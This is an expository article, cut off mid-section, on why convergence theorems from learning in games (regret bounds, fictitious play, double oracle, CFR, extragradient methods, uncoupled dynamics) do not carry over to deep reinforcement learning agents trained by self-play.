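# Why game-theoretic convergence results break down for deep reinforcement learning agents

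## What do convergence theorems for learning in games promise, and what do they assume?

Learning in games is the branch of game theory that studies how players adjust their behaviour as they repeat a game. Its central results are convergence theorems, which prove that players who follow a particular learning rule approach an equilibrium, a state in which no player has a reason to change. One of the earliest dates from 1951 and concerns a procedure that can be carried out by hand. Today, the learners that attract most attention are large neural networks that train by playing against copies of themselves. *An Overview of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Game Theoretical Perspective* (Yang and Wang, 2020) lists some of their successes up to 2019. AlphaGo beat top professionals at Go, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of human players of the video game StarCraft II, and OpenAI Five defeated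 the world champions at Dota 2, a video game for two teams of five.

When two programs learn a game by playing each other, a good record against the training partner is weak evidence that a learned strategy can be trusted, because the partner may have blind spots that the next opponent lacks. A convergence theorem would be much stronger evidence, since it can establish that no opponent does well against the learned strategy. But every such theorem has conditions, and deep reinforcement learning (training neural networks by reward) meets few of them.

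### Games, policies and equilibria

The simplest kind of game is a table of numbers. Player 1 picks a row and player 2 picks a column at the same time, then player 2 pays player 1 the number where they cross. For rock-paper-scissors, the table has three rows and three columns, with 1 where player 1 wins, −1 where they lose and 0 for a tie. This game is *zero-sum*, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss. Games without that restriction are *general-sum*. A *strategy* (the term game theorists prefer) or *policy* (the term machine learning researchers prefer) is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Always playing rock is a strategy, and so is rolling a die to decide.

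Most interesting games take more than one move, and in many of them the players can't see everything. A poker player can't see her opponent's cards, so she has to act the same way in all deals that look the same to her. Game theorists call a group of states that a player can't tell apart an *information set*, and a poker policy needs a probability for every action at every information set. Yang and Wang count more than 6 × 10¹⁶¹ information sets in two-player no-limit Texas hold'em.

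A *best response* is a strategy that does as well as possible against fixed opponents. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the others, so no player gains by deviating alone. The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, shows that every finite two-player zero-sum game has a number v, its *value*. Player 1 has a strategy that wins at least v on average against any opponent, player 2 has a strategy that loses at most v on average against any opponent, and a Nash equilibrium is a pair of such strategies. *Student of Games* (2021), a paper on one learning algorithm for many games, notes that equilibria in these games are also interchangeable, meaning that if the players choose their strategies from different equilibria, the resulting pair is still an equilibrium. With more players, or with payoffs that do not sum to zero,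 an equilibrium strategy offers no comparable protection.

Reinforcement learning traditionally studies one learner with no opponent. At each step the learner observes a state, takes an action, and receives a reward and a new state. It looks for the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards, usually with later rewards discounted. The value of a state is this expected sum from that state onward under a given policy, and the action value, or Q-value, is the same expectation with the first action fixed. In a small problem the learner can be *tabular*, storing a separate number for every state and action, so that changing one changes no other. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, which uses the same parameters to compute its answers for every state, so one update changes the answers for many states at once. The general term for this is *function approximation*.

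*Policy gradient* methods are a common family of deep learning methods for games. A policy network maps what the player observes to a probability for each action, while a value network estimates the reward still to come. After a batch of games, the training program compares the reward that followed each action with the value network's estimate. It then moves the policy's parameters a small step along the gradient, the direction that most rapidly raises the probability of actions that did better than expected. In two-player games, researchers usually apply these methods through *self-play*, in which the agent plays against a current or past copy of itself and treats that copy as part of its environment.

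Naive self-play does not explicitly seek an equilibrium. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* that it is easy to make naive self-play fail catastrophically. Some algorithms that learn only action values cannot randomize, and in rock-paper-scissors any deterministic policy loses every round to an opponent who knows it. Policy gradient agents can randomize, but their strategies generally cycle or wander, even without neural networks.

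### Measuring the distance to equilibrium

A learned pair of policies will never sit exactly at an equilibrium, so researchers need a measure of how far off it is. Write J(π₁, π₂) for the average payoff to player 1 when the players use policies π₁ and π₂; in a zero-sum game this is also player 2's average loss. Rudolph and colleagues define *exploitability* as

$$\mathrm{expl}(\pi_1,\pi_2)=\frac{1}{2}\left[\max_{\pi_1'}J(\pi_1',\pi_2)-\min_{\pi_2'}J(\pi_1,\pi_2')\right].$$

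The first term is what a best-responding opponent earns in player 1's seat against π₂. The second is what π₁ earns against a best-responding opponent in player 2's seat. Half the difference is what this opponent wins per game, on average, if it plays each seat half the time. Any advantage the game gives to one seat is in both terms, so it cancels. Exploitability is zero at a Nash equilibrium and positive everywhere else.

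If both players in rock-paper-scissors always play rock, either can switch to paper and win every round. Player 1's best deviation earns 1 and player 2's holds player 1 to −1, so exploitability is ½(1 + 1) = 1, the worst possible value. If both instead play rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each, paper wins 40% of rounds against that policy and loses 30%, for an average payoff of 0.1. Rock averages 0.3 − 0.3 = 0, and scissors averages 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1. Player 1's best deviation therefore earns 0.1, player 2's holds player 1 to −0.1, and exploitability is 0.1. If both play the uniform mix, every action averages 0 against it, so exploitability is 0.

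Published exploitability figures are comparable only if they treat the factor of one half the same way. *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) defines exploitability without it, so the 40/30/30 mix has an exploitability of 0.2. The undivided quantity is also called the *duality gap*.

### From low regret to equilibrium

A large share of the convergence theorems for zero-sum games rest on one short argument about regret. A player's *regret* after T rounds is how much more she would have earned with the best single fixed strategy in hindsight. Let x₁, …, x_T be the strategies that player 1 used, y₁, …, y_T those of player 2, and u(x, y) the expected payoff to player 1. Then

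$$R_1=\max_x\sum_{t=1}^T u(x,y_t)-\sum_{t=1}^T u(x_t,y_t),\qquad R_2=\sum_{t=1}^T u(x_t,y_t)-\min_y\sum_{t=1}^T u(x_t,y).$$

A learner has low regret ("no regret" in the literature) if its total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, so that regret per round goes to zero. Some learners guarantee this however the opponent behaves. Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, recall the classic result that a learner can keep its regret to the order of √T even when an adversary picks the payoffs.

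The link to equilibrium goes back to Freund and Schapire (1999), in *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights*, who drew a new proof of the minimax theorem from the same analysis. Add the two regrets. The sum of what the players actually earned appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, and it cancels:

$$R_1+R_2=\max_x\sum_{t=1}^T u(x,y_t)-\min_y\sum_{t=1}^T u(x_t,y).$$

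Now let x̄ and ȳ be the averages of each player's strategies over the T rounds. In a game given by a payoff table, u is linear in each player's strategy. What x earns on average against y₁, …, y_T is then exactly what it earns against ȳ, and the same holds for y against x̄. Dividing by T gives

$$\frac{R_1+R_2}{T}=\max_x u(x,\bar y)-\min_y u(\bar x,y)=2\,\mathrm{expl}(\bar x,\bar y).$$

When the payoff is linear in each player's strategy, the exploitability of the average strategies after T rounds is the sum of the players' regrets divided by 2T, or (R₁ + R₂)/(2T). If the payoff is concave in player 1's strategy and convex in player 2's, this value is an upper bound, because a player does at least as well by playing the average of several strategies as by receiving the average of their payoffs (Jensen's inequality). If each player's regret is √T, exploitability is at most 0.01 after ten thousand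 rounds.

The cancellation in this proof requires a zero-sum game. *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2013) shows that if the two payoffs sum to at most δ and the regrets per round vanish, then in the limit neither player can gain more than 2δ by deviating from the average strategies. In general-sum games, vanishing regret guarantees only a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, a joint pattern of play in which nobody would gain by committing beforehand to a single fixed action. The players' choices in such a pattern may depend on each other, so playing the average strategies independently need not be an equilibrium.

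The strategy set must be convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members; otherwise x̄ might not be a strategy that anyone can use. The payoff of a mixture must also be at least as good for the player using it as the mixture of payoffs. Probability distributions over the rows of a payoff table meet both conditions. Low-regret learning rules also rely on convexity, since their usual guarantees cover a learner who picks points from a closed convex set and faces linear payoffs.

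The theorem applies to the *average iterates*, x̄ and ȳ, and guarantees nothing about the *last iterates*, x_T and y_T, which are the strategies the players hold when training stops. Suppose both players cycle through rock, paper and scissors in step. Every round is a tie, and no fixed action would have earned more than zero over a full cycle, so neither player has any regret after each cycle. Their average strategies are uniform and cannot be exploited, but the strategy either player holds in any given round has an exploitability of 1.

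The argument also assumes that the regrets are small, which depends on feedback. The √T result that Cai and colleagues cite applies to a learner that finds out after every round what each available action would have earned. An agent that sees only its own reward has to estimate the rest, which slows learning. For learners whose last iterate converges, Cai and colleagues prove an error of order 1/T with full feedback and, ignoring logarithmic factors, T^(−1/5) with rewards alone. Cutting the error to a tenth takes ten times as many rounds at the first rate and 100,000 times as many at the second.

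### Fictitious play, double oracle and counterfactual regret minimization

Researchers who wanted deep agents with guarantees have mostly started from one of three older algorithms, each with a convergence proof for tabular strategies.

In *fictitious play*, which George Brown proposed around 1950, each player best-responds in every round to the mix of all the opponent's past actions. Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved that the players' action frequencies approach equilibrium in any finite two-player zero-sum game. UCLA's lecture notes *Approximating the Solution* work through a game with three actions per player and a value of 0.5. After 13 rounds, player 1's past choices, used as a mixed strategy, guarantee her 0.385 per round. The guarantee falls to 0.286 one round later and reaches 0.484 by round 91. The theorem guarantees little beyond these frequencies,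 as an exercise in the same notes shows. In a game with two actions each, one player follows fictitious play and her opponent, who knows this, predicts every move. Her long-run frequencies still converge to her optimal strategy, but she loses twice the value of the game on average because she plays her actions in a predictable order.

Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the duality gap in fictitious play shrinks like 1/√t after t rounds. A first counterexample, from 2014, relied on an adversary to break ties between equally good actions. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) gives a counterexample without such an adversary, a game with ten actions per player in which the gap shrinks only like t^(−1/3). *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) constructs, for every whole number k ≥ 2, a game with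 (k+1)² − 5 actions per player and a gap of order t^(−1/k). With 31 actions per player, for example, the gap shrinks like t^(−1/5). *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (2026) presents zero-sum games in which the players' average strategies approach the set of equilibria but never settle on a single equilibrium.

McMahan, Gordon and Blum introduced the *double oracle* algorithm in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (2003). It starts with one policy per player and solves the small game in which the players may use only the policies found so far. It then computes each player's best response to the other's strategy in that solution, adds these responses to the collection, and repeats. When neither best response is new, the solution of the small game is an equilibrium of the full game. The algorithm must converge in a finite game because there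 are finitely many deterministic policies to add. On the robot path-planning problems it was designed for, it stopped after 14 to 47 iterations.

The double oracle algorithm is guaranteed to finish in a finite number of iterations, but that number can be very large. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024) gives an example in which both players name a number from 0 to n − 1. The higher number scores 1, or 2 if it is higher by exactly one. In equilibrium, both players name the top number. But the best response to any lower number is the next number up, so the algorithm climbs only one step per iteration. If the players spell out their numbers in binary, one digit per move, a game of twenty moves has about a million numbers, and the expected number of iterations from a random start is of that order. Zhang and Sandholm add that tens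 or hundreds of iterations are usually enough in practice. The theorem is too weak to explain why the algorithm has worked so well, which must be partly due to the games people have tried it on.

*Counterfactual regret minimization* (CFR) extends the regret argument to games with many moves and hidden information. *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, 2007) describes a method that keeps a running total for every action at every information set. The total measures how much better the action would have done there than the policy in use, with each round weighted by the probability that chance and the opponent would lead to that information set if the player tried to reach it. The next policy plays each action in proportion to its positive regret. If the totals are 3 for calling, 1 for raising and −2 for folding, the player calls three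 times in four, raises once in four and never folds. The paper proves that a player's regret in the whole game is at most the sum of the positive regrets at her information sets, and that after T rounds, regret per round falls at least as fast as 1/√T. The average policies of two such players therefore approach equilibrium. The proof can treat each information set as a separate problem because changing the policy at one does not change the policy at the others.

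In a game with several moves, averaging policies separately at each move can produce a policy that performs differently from the mixture it is meant to represent. Suppose a player moves twice and wins only by going left both times, and she has used two policies, one that always goes left and one that always goes right. Tossing a coin at the start of the game to choose between them wins half the time. Averaging their probabilities separately at each move gives left a probability of ½ each time, which wins only a quarter of the time. CFR avoids this error by weighting each past policy, at each information set, by how likely the player's own actions under that policy were to get her there. The always-right policy never reaches the second move, so it has no weight there, and the average policy always goes left at that move. The average policy therefore wins half the time, the same as the coin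 toss.

In 2007 Zinkevich and colleagues ran a sampled version of CFR for two billion iterations on a simplified form of two-player limit hold'em with 1.65 × 10¹² states. An opponent confined to the simplified game could win at most 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand against the resulting strategy, compared with 750 thousandths against a player who always folds. Their general bound is useless at this scale because it grows with the number of information sets, here tens of millions, and shrinks only with the square root of the number of iterations, here about 45,000. It is hundreds of times larger than the entire range of payoffs. They report a much tighter bound for poker in particular. The 2.2 figure does not measure how much an opponent could win in real hold'em, where computing a best response was infeasible.

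### The assumptions

Put together, the proofs call for the following. No single theorem needs every item in full.

1. A convex strategy set, with a payoff that is concave in the player's own strategy. Tables of probabilities qualify if the player mixes them in the right way. The parameters of a neural network in general do not.
2. Averages that can be played. Fictitious play and CFR bring the exploitability of an average over all of training to zero, and the learner has to store that average or be able to reconstruct it. Double oracle likewise ends with a mixture of many policies, which the player must keep.
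3. Accurate values in every situation. Fictitious play and double oracle require exact best responses, and each of those is a full reinforcement learning problem when a network has to find it. CFR requires correct values at every information set, including those that the current policies hardly ever reach.
4. Opponents that are fixed or follow a matching rule. The standard proofs for a single reinforcement learner suppose an environment whose workings never change, and an opponent who is also learning is not like that. A low-regret learner can cope with any opponent, but the average strategies are near equilibrium only if the opponent's regret is low too.
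5. A two-player zero-sum game, or one that is special in a similar way. Cai and colleagues extend the regret argument to zero-sum networks of two-player games, and fictitious play also converges in games where all players have identical interests. General-sum games have no such theorem.

Deep reinforcement learning agents usually fail to meet several of these conditions at once. The theorems remain true, but they don't apply to these agents, which may end up close to equilibrium or far from it.

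## Do gradient learners converge before any neural network is involved?

Gradient learners can fail to converge even when each strategy is a single number and every gradient is exact. Neural networks can't be the cause of these failures, and only some have a known fix.

### Circling the equilibrium

In matching pennies, two players show heads with probabilities p and q, and the second player wins a coin if the pennies match and loses one if they differ. She expects to win (2p − 1)(2q − 1) coins, which is xy if x = 2p − 1 and y = 2q − 1. The first player chooses x to make xy small, and the second chooses y to make it large. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0, where both players toss a fair coin. Exploitability at any (x, y) is (|x| + |y|)/2.

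In *gradient descent-ascent* (GDA), both players follow the gradient of the shared payoff, one downhill and one uphill. The slope of xy is y in the x direction and x in the y direction. If the players adjust continuously, x changes at rate −y and y at rate x, so the squared distance to equilibrium changes at rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}(x^2+y^2)=2x(-y)+2y(x)=0.$$

The players circle the equilibrium forever at their starting distance from it, even though each is always improving against the other's current choice. While y is positive, x falls. Once x is negative, y falls, and when y drops below zero, x starts to rise again.

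A computer program has to take steps of some finite size h. If both players update at the same time,

$$x_{t+1}=x_t-h\,y_t,\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t+h\,x_t,$$

then squaring and adding gives x² + y² multiplied by 1 + h². Each step follows the tangent of the circle and lands slightly outside it, so the distance grows by a factor of √(1 + h²). With h = 0.1 that is only half a percent per step, but after 1,000 steps the players are about 145 times as far from equilibrium as they were at the start. Smaller steps slow the spiral without reversing it. With h = 0.01, the same stretch of continuous time takes 10,000 steps and the distance grows by about 65%. Reducing the step size during training doesn't help either, since every factor is still above 1. In matching pennies itself, where x and y must stay between −1 and 1, the players spiral outwards until they reach the edge.

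The averages can approach equilibrium, as the regret argument would suggest, but only with a suitable step size. Since y changes by hx at each step, the average of x over T steps is (y_T − y₀)/(hT), and the average of y has the same form. With h = 0.1 and a start at distance 1, the average after 1,000 steps is about 1.45 from equilibrium, further away than the starting point. With h = 1/√T, which is about 0.03 here, the average is within 0.09 of equilibrium, although the last iterate is still further away than the starting point.

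### Three repairs

The smallest change is to let the players take turns, so that the second player responds to the new x instead of the old one. These *alternating* updates keep x² + y² − hxy exactly constant, so the players move around an ellipse instead of spiralling outwards. For h = 0.1, their distance from equilibrium stays within about 5% of its starting value. Their average strategies approach equilibrium, but their current strategies keep circling it.

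The *extragradient* method, which G. M. Korpelevich published in 1976, does bring the players in. Each player takes a trial step, measures the gradient at the trial point, and then applies that gradient from the original position:

$$\hat x=x_t-h\,y_t,\quad \hat y=y_t+h\,x_t,\qquad x_{t+1}=x_t-h\,\hat y,\quad y_{t+1}=y_t+h\,\hat x.$$

Substituting the trial values gives x_{t+1} = (1 − h²)x_t − hy_t and y_{t+1} = (1 − h²)y_t + hx_t. Each step multiplies the squared distance from the origin by 1 − h² + h⁴, which is below 1 for any step size under 1. With h = 0.1, the distance falls to about 0.7% of its starting value after 1,000 steps. Each step needs two gradients, so with the same number of gradients as 1,000 steps of plain GDA, the distance falls to about 8%. In this game, the extragradient step is algebraically identical to a plain GDA step on the payoff xy + (h/2)(x² − y²), which slightly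 penalizes each player for being away from zero.

*Optimistic* updates get a similar effect from one gradient per step. Each player uses twice the current gradient minus the previous one, which is a guess at the next gradient:

$$x_{t+1}=x_t-2h\,y_t+h\,y_{t-1},\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t+2h\,x_t-h\,x_{t-1}.$$

The distance falls to about 0.6% over the same 1,000 steps. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) lists both methods among those that provably converge to equilibrium in zero-sum games.

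These rates assume exact gradients, and reinforcement learning agents have to estimate theirs from sampled games. Suppose every gradient in the extragradient method carries an independent random error with mean zero and root-mean-square size σ. The average squared distance then settles at

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{1+h^2}{1-h^2},$$

which is more than σ² however small h is. A smaller step weakens the inward pull by the same factor as it reduces the damage from noise. What does help is a trial step that is much longer than the real one. With a trial step of 0.1 and a real step of 0.001, the players settle at a typical distance of about 0.07σ. Larger batches of games also help, because they reduce σ itself.

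### Monotonicity

The proofs for extragradient and optimistic updates usually rely on a condition called *monotonicity*. Write z for the players' strategies taken together, and let F(z) be the list of each player's gradient of her own cost with respect to her own strategy. For a zero-sum payoff f that x minimizes and y maximizes, F = (∂f/∂x, −∂f/∂y), and a GDA step subtracts hF(z) from z. The game is monotone if, for every pair of points z and z′,

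$$\bigl(F(z)-F(z')\bigr)\cdot(z-z')\ge 0.$$

In a monotone game, two runs of continuous-time gradient learning that start from different points never move further apart, because the squared distance between them changes at a rate of −2 times the left-hand side. If one run starts at an equilibrium, it stays there, so the other never gets further from that equilibrium than it was at the start.

Players that don't drift away may still fail to converge. For xy, the left-hand side is zero for every pair of points, so the distance between them stays constant in continuous time, and the error from finite steps pushes the players outwards. If the left-hand side is at least μ‖z − z′‖² for some positive μ, the game is *strongly monotone*, and plain GDA converges with a small enough step. Adding (μ/2)(x² − y²) to xy makes the game strongly monotone, and GDA then converges whenever the step size h is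 below 2μ/(1 + μ²).

A smooth two-player zero-sum game is monotone exactly when the payoff is convex in the minimizing player's strategy and concave in the maximizing player's. Every game defined by a payoff table is monotone, because its expected payoff is linear in each player's probabilities, and linear functions are both convex and concave. So for tabular strategies in one-shot zero-sum games, cycling is caused by plain GDA's update rule, and a better rule can remove it.

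### Equilibria that repel

Without monotonicity, an equilibrium can repel gradient learners. *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games* (Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry, 2018) studies this with small quadratic games. In a numerical case of its general-sum example, player 1 chooses x to minimize x²/2 + 4xy, and player 2 chooses y to minimize y²/2 + xy. Each function is convex in the player's own variable, and x = y = 0 is the only Nash equilibrium. But player 1's best response to y is −4y and player 2's best response to x is −x, so a deviation is four times as large after both have responded in turn. Under gradient learning with step size h = 0.1, players who start at x = 2ε, y = −ε move directly away from equilibrium, and their distance from it grows by 10% per step. After 50 steps they are 117 times as far from equilibrium as they started.

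The matrix of derivatives of F, called the *Jacobian*, has eigenvalues of 3 and −1 in this game. Small deviations shrink in directions whose eigenvalues have a positive real part and grow in those whose eigenvalues have a negative real part. A point with both kinds of eigenvalue is a *strict saddle*. Learners converge to it only if they start with no component in the growing direction, which has probability zero from a random start. The extragradient method does not fix this, because it multiplies a deviation along an eigenvalue λ by 1 − hλ + h²λ². For λ = −1 and h = 0.1 this factor is 1.11, so the deviation grows slightly faster than under plain GDA.

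This can't happen in a two-player zero-sum game if, at the equilibrium, each player's payoff curves strictly downward in that player's own strategy. The players' effects on each other's gradients are equal and opposite, so the cross terms cancel and only the stabilizing curvature is left. Mazumdar and colleagues prove that all such equilibria attract gradient learners that start nearby.

Gradient learners in a zero-sum game can also settle at a point that is not an equilibrium. Suppose x minimizes and y maximizes x² + 2xy + y²/2. Gradient learning converges to x = y = 0, even though y = 0 is the maximizing player's worst response to x = 0 and she would gain by moving in either direction. She stays there only because the other player's adjustments keep pulling her back. The payoff isn't concave in y, so the game fails the convexity conditions of the classical theorems.

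Single-agent gradient descent avoids most of this behaviour because it always moves downhill on one function, so it can't return to a point it has left. In most games, the players' combined updates don't descend any single function. Mazumdar and colleagues note that gradient learning in general-sum games can produce two well-known systems from physics. The Van der Pol oscillator, which settles into a permanent cycle, arises from a two-player game, and the chaotic Lorenz system arises from a three-player game.

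The same paper proves that players who use noisy but unbiased gradients also avoid strict saddles with probability one, provided that step sizes shrink at the usual rate, the noise acts in every direction, and the strategies stay bounded. The result covers policy gradient methods with unbiased gradient estimates.

### Linear-quadratic games

Quadratic toy games have no states and no sequence of moves, so they are some way from reinforcement learning. Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues (2019), in *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games*, close part of the gap with a standard problem from control theory. Several players jointly steer a system whose state z is a list of numbers, such as positions and speeds. At each time step player i applies a control u_i, and the state becomes

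$$z(t+1)=A\,z(t)+\sum_i B_i\,u_i(t).$$

The matrix A describes how the system moves by itself, and B_i describes the effect of player i's control. Each player uses a linear policy, u_i = −K_i z, and learns the matrix K_i by following the exact gradient of her own total cost,

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\left[z(t)^{\top}Q_i\,z(t)+u_i(t)^{\top}R_i\,u_i(t)\right].$$

The Q_i term penalizes player i for deviations of the state from zero, and the R_i term penalizes her control effort. Players can weight these penalties differently, so the game is general-sum.

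This setting should favour convergence. With one player, it is the *linear-quadratic regulator*, for which policy gradient provably finds the best policy even though the problem isn't convex. In the two-player zero-sum case, policy gradient converges to equilibrium if it starts nearby, and a variant that projects the policies back into a permitted set converges globally.

In the general-sum game, too, the learners can stop only at a Nash equilibrium. Suppose every player's gradient is zero. If the other players' policies are fixed, player i faces a one-player regulator problem with slightly different dynamics. In that problem, a zero gradient implies a globally optimal policy, as long as the random initial states cover every direction. Every player is therefore already best-responding to the others, so the point is a Nash equilibrium.

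But the equilibrium can still be a strict saddle. Mazumdar and colleagues prove that in such games policy gradient almost surely fails to reach it, even with arbitrarily small steps and a random start in a tiny ball around it. If the game has only one equilibrium, the learners then have no fixed set of policies to converge to.

To find out how often this happens, they sampled two-player games with a two-number state and one control per player, which left only four parameters to learn in total. For each setting of the costs and controls, they drew 1,000 matrices A with entries uniform between 0 and 1, computed an equilibrium, and checked the eigenvalues there. The equilibrium was a strict saddle in 0% to 25% of the games, depending on the setting. The failure exists regardless of these counts, but they come from one narrow family of games, and the highest comes from its worst setting, so they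 are weak evidence of how common the problem is in games at large. The paper's statements about one control parameter, b, also conflict. It reports strict saddles in at least 5% of games for every tested cost setting with b = 0, but none for b between −0.5 and 0.5 at one pair of cost settings within the tested ranges.

The researchers then ran policy gradient on two of the games, starting within 0.25 of equilibrium. In one game, the Jacobian's eigenvalues were 10.88, 2.02, −0.21 and −0.06. With their step size of 0.05, a small deviation from equilibrium in the first eigenvalue's direction more than halves at every step, while one in the third's doubles about every 66 steps. The players can therefore appear to converge at first. In both games they moved away from equilibrium and settled into a *limit cycle*, a closed loop that they reached from different starting points and then repeated.

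Averaging over the cycle gives the equilibrium in the xy game, but in these two games the players' average parameters settled somewhere else, and their average costs didn't generally match the equilibrium costs. The regret argument offers no guarantee here, because these games aren't zero-sum.

### Limits on any learning rule

*Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) shows that no rule in a large class, however clever, converges to Nash equilibrium in every game. These rules are *uncoupled*, meaning that the way a player changes her strategy may depend on everyone's current strategies and her own payoffs, but not on the other players' payoffs. Ordinary gradient learning is uncoupled, and so is nearly any rule for players who don't know each other's payoffs.

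Their three-player example gives a short proof. The players stand in a circle with two actions each, and each wants to choose differently from the next player. In the only equilibrium, all three play each action with probability 0.5. If player 3's payoffs change slightly, player 1 must play one action with a slightly different probability, say 0.51, to keep player 3 indifferent, while players 2 and 3 still use 0.5. A rule that converges in every game must stop at this new equilibrium, so player 1 must keep her probability unchanged when she is at 0.51 and the others are at 0.5. But her own payoffs are the same in both games and her rule doesn't depend on player 3's, so she must also keep her probability unchanged at that point in the original game, where it isn't an equilibrium.

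So if only player 1 drifts from the original equilibrium, her own rule doesn't push her back. The same is true of the other two players, so all the diagonal entries of the Jacobian are zero. The eigenvalues of a matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal entries, which is zero here. For the equilibrium to attract learners, all the eigenvalues would need negative real parts, but then they couldn't add up to zero.

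The theorem shows that no smooth, deterministic, continuous-time uncoupled rule can guarantee that the players' current strategies converge to the Nash equilibrium from every starting point, and do so exponentially fast once they are close. This holds even if the rule only has to work for a family of very similar games, each with a single equilibrium. The proof doesn't assume that players try to improve their payoffs, so the obstacle is that they lack information about each other's payoffs, not that they choose badly.

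Uncoupled rules can still converge in special classes such as two-player zero-sum games, where a player who knows her own payoffs also knows her opponent's. In general games, they can reach *correlated equilibria*, in which a mediator privately recommends an action to each player from a joint distribution and no player gains by disobeying. Hart and Mas-Colell's *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* shows that uncoupled players who experiment at random and remember the last two rounds can almost surely reach a Nash equilibrium in which no player randomizes, if the game has one. Their methods are search procedures, and the guarantee that they eventually succeed does not establish that they are fast enough to use.

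Knowing each other's payoffs does not guarantee that players will converge to a Nash equilibrium. Milionis and colleagues study a two-player game with three actions per player in which the Nash equilibria form a closed loop. The set of all strategy pairs is a solid block without holes. Continuous, memoryless motion cannot draw the whole block steadily onto the loop, because that would turn a solid shape into a ring without tearing it, which is topologically impossible.

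This theorem is narrower than the paper's abstract, which describes it as showing that some starting points can never reach equilibrium. Milionis and colleagues rule out a rule whose *chain recurrent* points are exactly the Nash equilibria. A point is chain recurrent if the players can return to it by following the rule while their strategies get arbitrarily small nudges from time to time. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, point out that a trivial rule reaches equilibrium from every start in every game, by choosing one equilibrium in advance and moving straight towards it. Even if this rule also halts at every other equilibrium on the way, small nudges along the loop can return the players to the far side of the loop. From there they cross the middle of the loop again, so the points they cross are chain recurrent even though they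 aren't equilibria.

The loop is also a coincidence of the payoffs, and almost any small change to them leaves only isolated equilibria. For every such *nondegenerate* game, Milionis and colleagues construct a rule that meets their strict definition. They extend the impossibility to approximate equilibria for a set of games with positive volume and, by numerical calculation, for errors up to about 0.09 when payoffs run from 0 to 1. But this version requires the chain recurrent points to be exactly the approximate equilibria, so it doesn't rule out a learner that only has to finish close to an equilibrium.

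The remaining difficulty is computational. A rule that moves straight to an equilibrium must find one first, and nobody knows an algorithm that does this for general-sum games in *polynomial time*, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the game's size. *PPAD* is the class of problems that reduce to finding a Nash equilibrium, and most complexity theorists believe that some of them cannot be solved in polynomial time. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that if some rule converges to Nash equilibrium in every game, and each of its steps can be computed in polynomial time, then every PPAD problem can be solved in polynomial time. The known hardness of finding equilibria does not already imply this, because the rule could still need exponentially many steps.

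They prove the conjecture for rules that move in a straight line to an equilibrium. One step of such a rule reveals a line that contains an equilibrium, and they give a polynomial-time method for finding equilibria on a line. Another family of rules divides the strategies into regions and moves toward a different equilibrium in each. For this family, they show that efficiently computable steps would imply a different unlikely result, that randomized algorithms can efficiently solve every problem in the class NP. They also show that if a rule had an efficiently computable measure of progress that improved at every step until equilibrium, PPAD would equal the class CLS, which is widely thought to be smaller.

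The general conjecture is still open, and Biggar and colleagues give a reason it may stay that way. A natural proof would query the supposed rule at a modest number of points and work out an equilibrium from the answers. They show that, if PPAD is hard, an adversary can answer every query with steps the questioner could have computed alone, and then produce a convergent rule that fits all the answers. A proof would therefore have to use something about how the rule computes its steps. The conjecture wouldn't matter for two-player zero-sum games, because linear programming finds their equilibria in polynomial time.

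## What changes when a strategy is the output of a neural network?

In two-player zero-sum games given by a payoff table, gradient learners cycle because of a poor update rule, and using the extragradient method instead stops the cycling. This fix assumes that each learner adjusts its probabilities directly, but a deep agent adjusts the parameters of a network that outputs the probabilities. The payoff is still linear in each player's probabilities, but it is usually neither convex nor concave in the parameters. A *hidden game* is one that is convex-concave in the players' strategies but not in the parameters that produce them.

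### The network's Jacobian

Let θ be the list of player 1's parameters and x(θ) the list of probabilities that her network computes from them. The network's *Jacobian*, J, is the table of slopes that connects the two. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which probability i changes as parameter j changes. Suppose player 1 wants to make the payoff f small, and let g be the gradient of f with respect to her probabilities. A tabular gradient learner would move x in the direction −g. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the parameters is Jᵀg, so with a network

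$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=-J^{\top}g,\qquad \frac{dx}{dt}=J\,\frac{d\theta}{dt}=-JJ^{\top}g.$$

The matrix JJᵀ can change the size and direction of every move, and it varies as the parameters change.

A neural network also ties together a player's choices in different situations. Suppose a network has a single parameter w, and raising w by a small amount raises the probability of betting by a quarter of that amount with both a good hand and a bad one. The player would gain by betting more with the good hand and less with the bad one, and a change in the betting probability affects her payoff twice as much with the good hand. A gradient step then raises w, so she bets more with both. Her payoff improves overall, but her play with the bad hand gets worse. The convergence proof for counterfactual regret minimization treats each information set as a separate problem, so it doesn't allow for side effects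 like this.

### Matching pennies with one parameter each

The smallest hidden version of matching pennies gives each player one parameter and a *sigmoid*, an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a}},\qquad q=\frac{1}{1+e^{-b}}.$$

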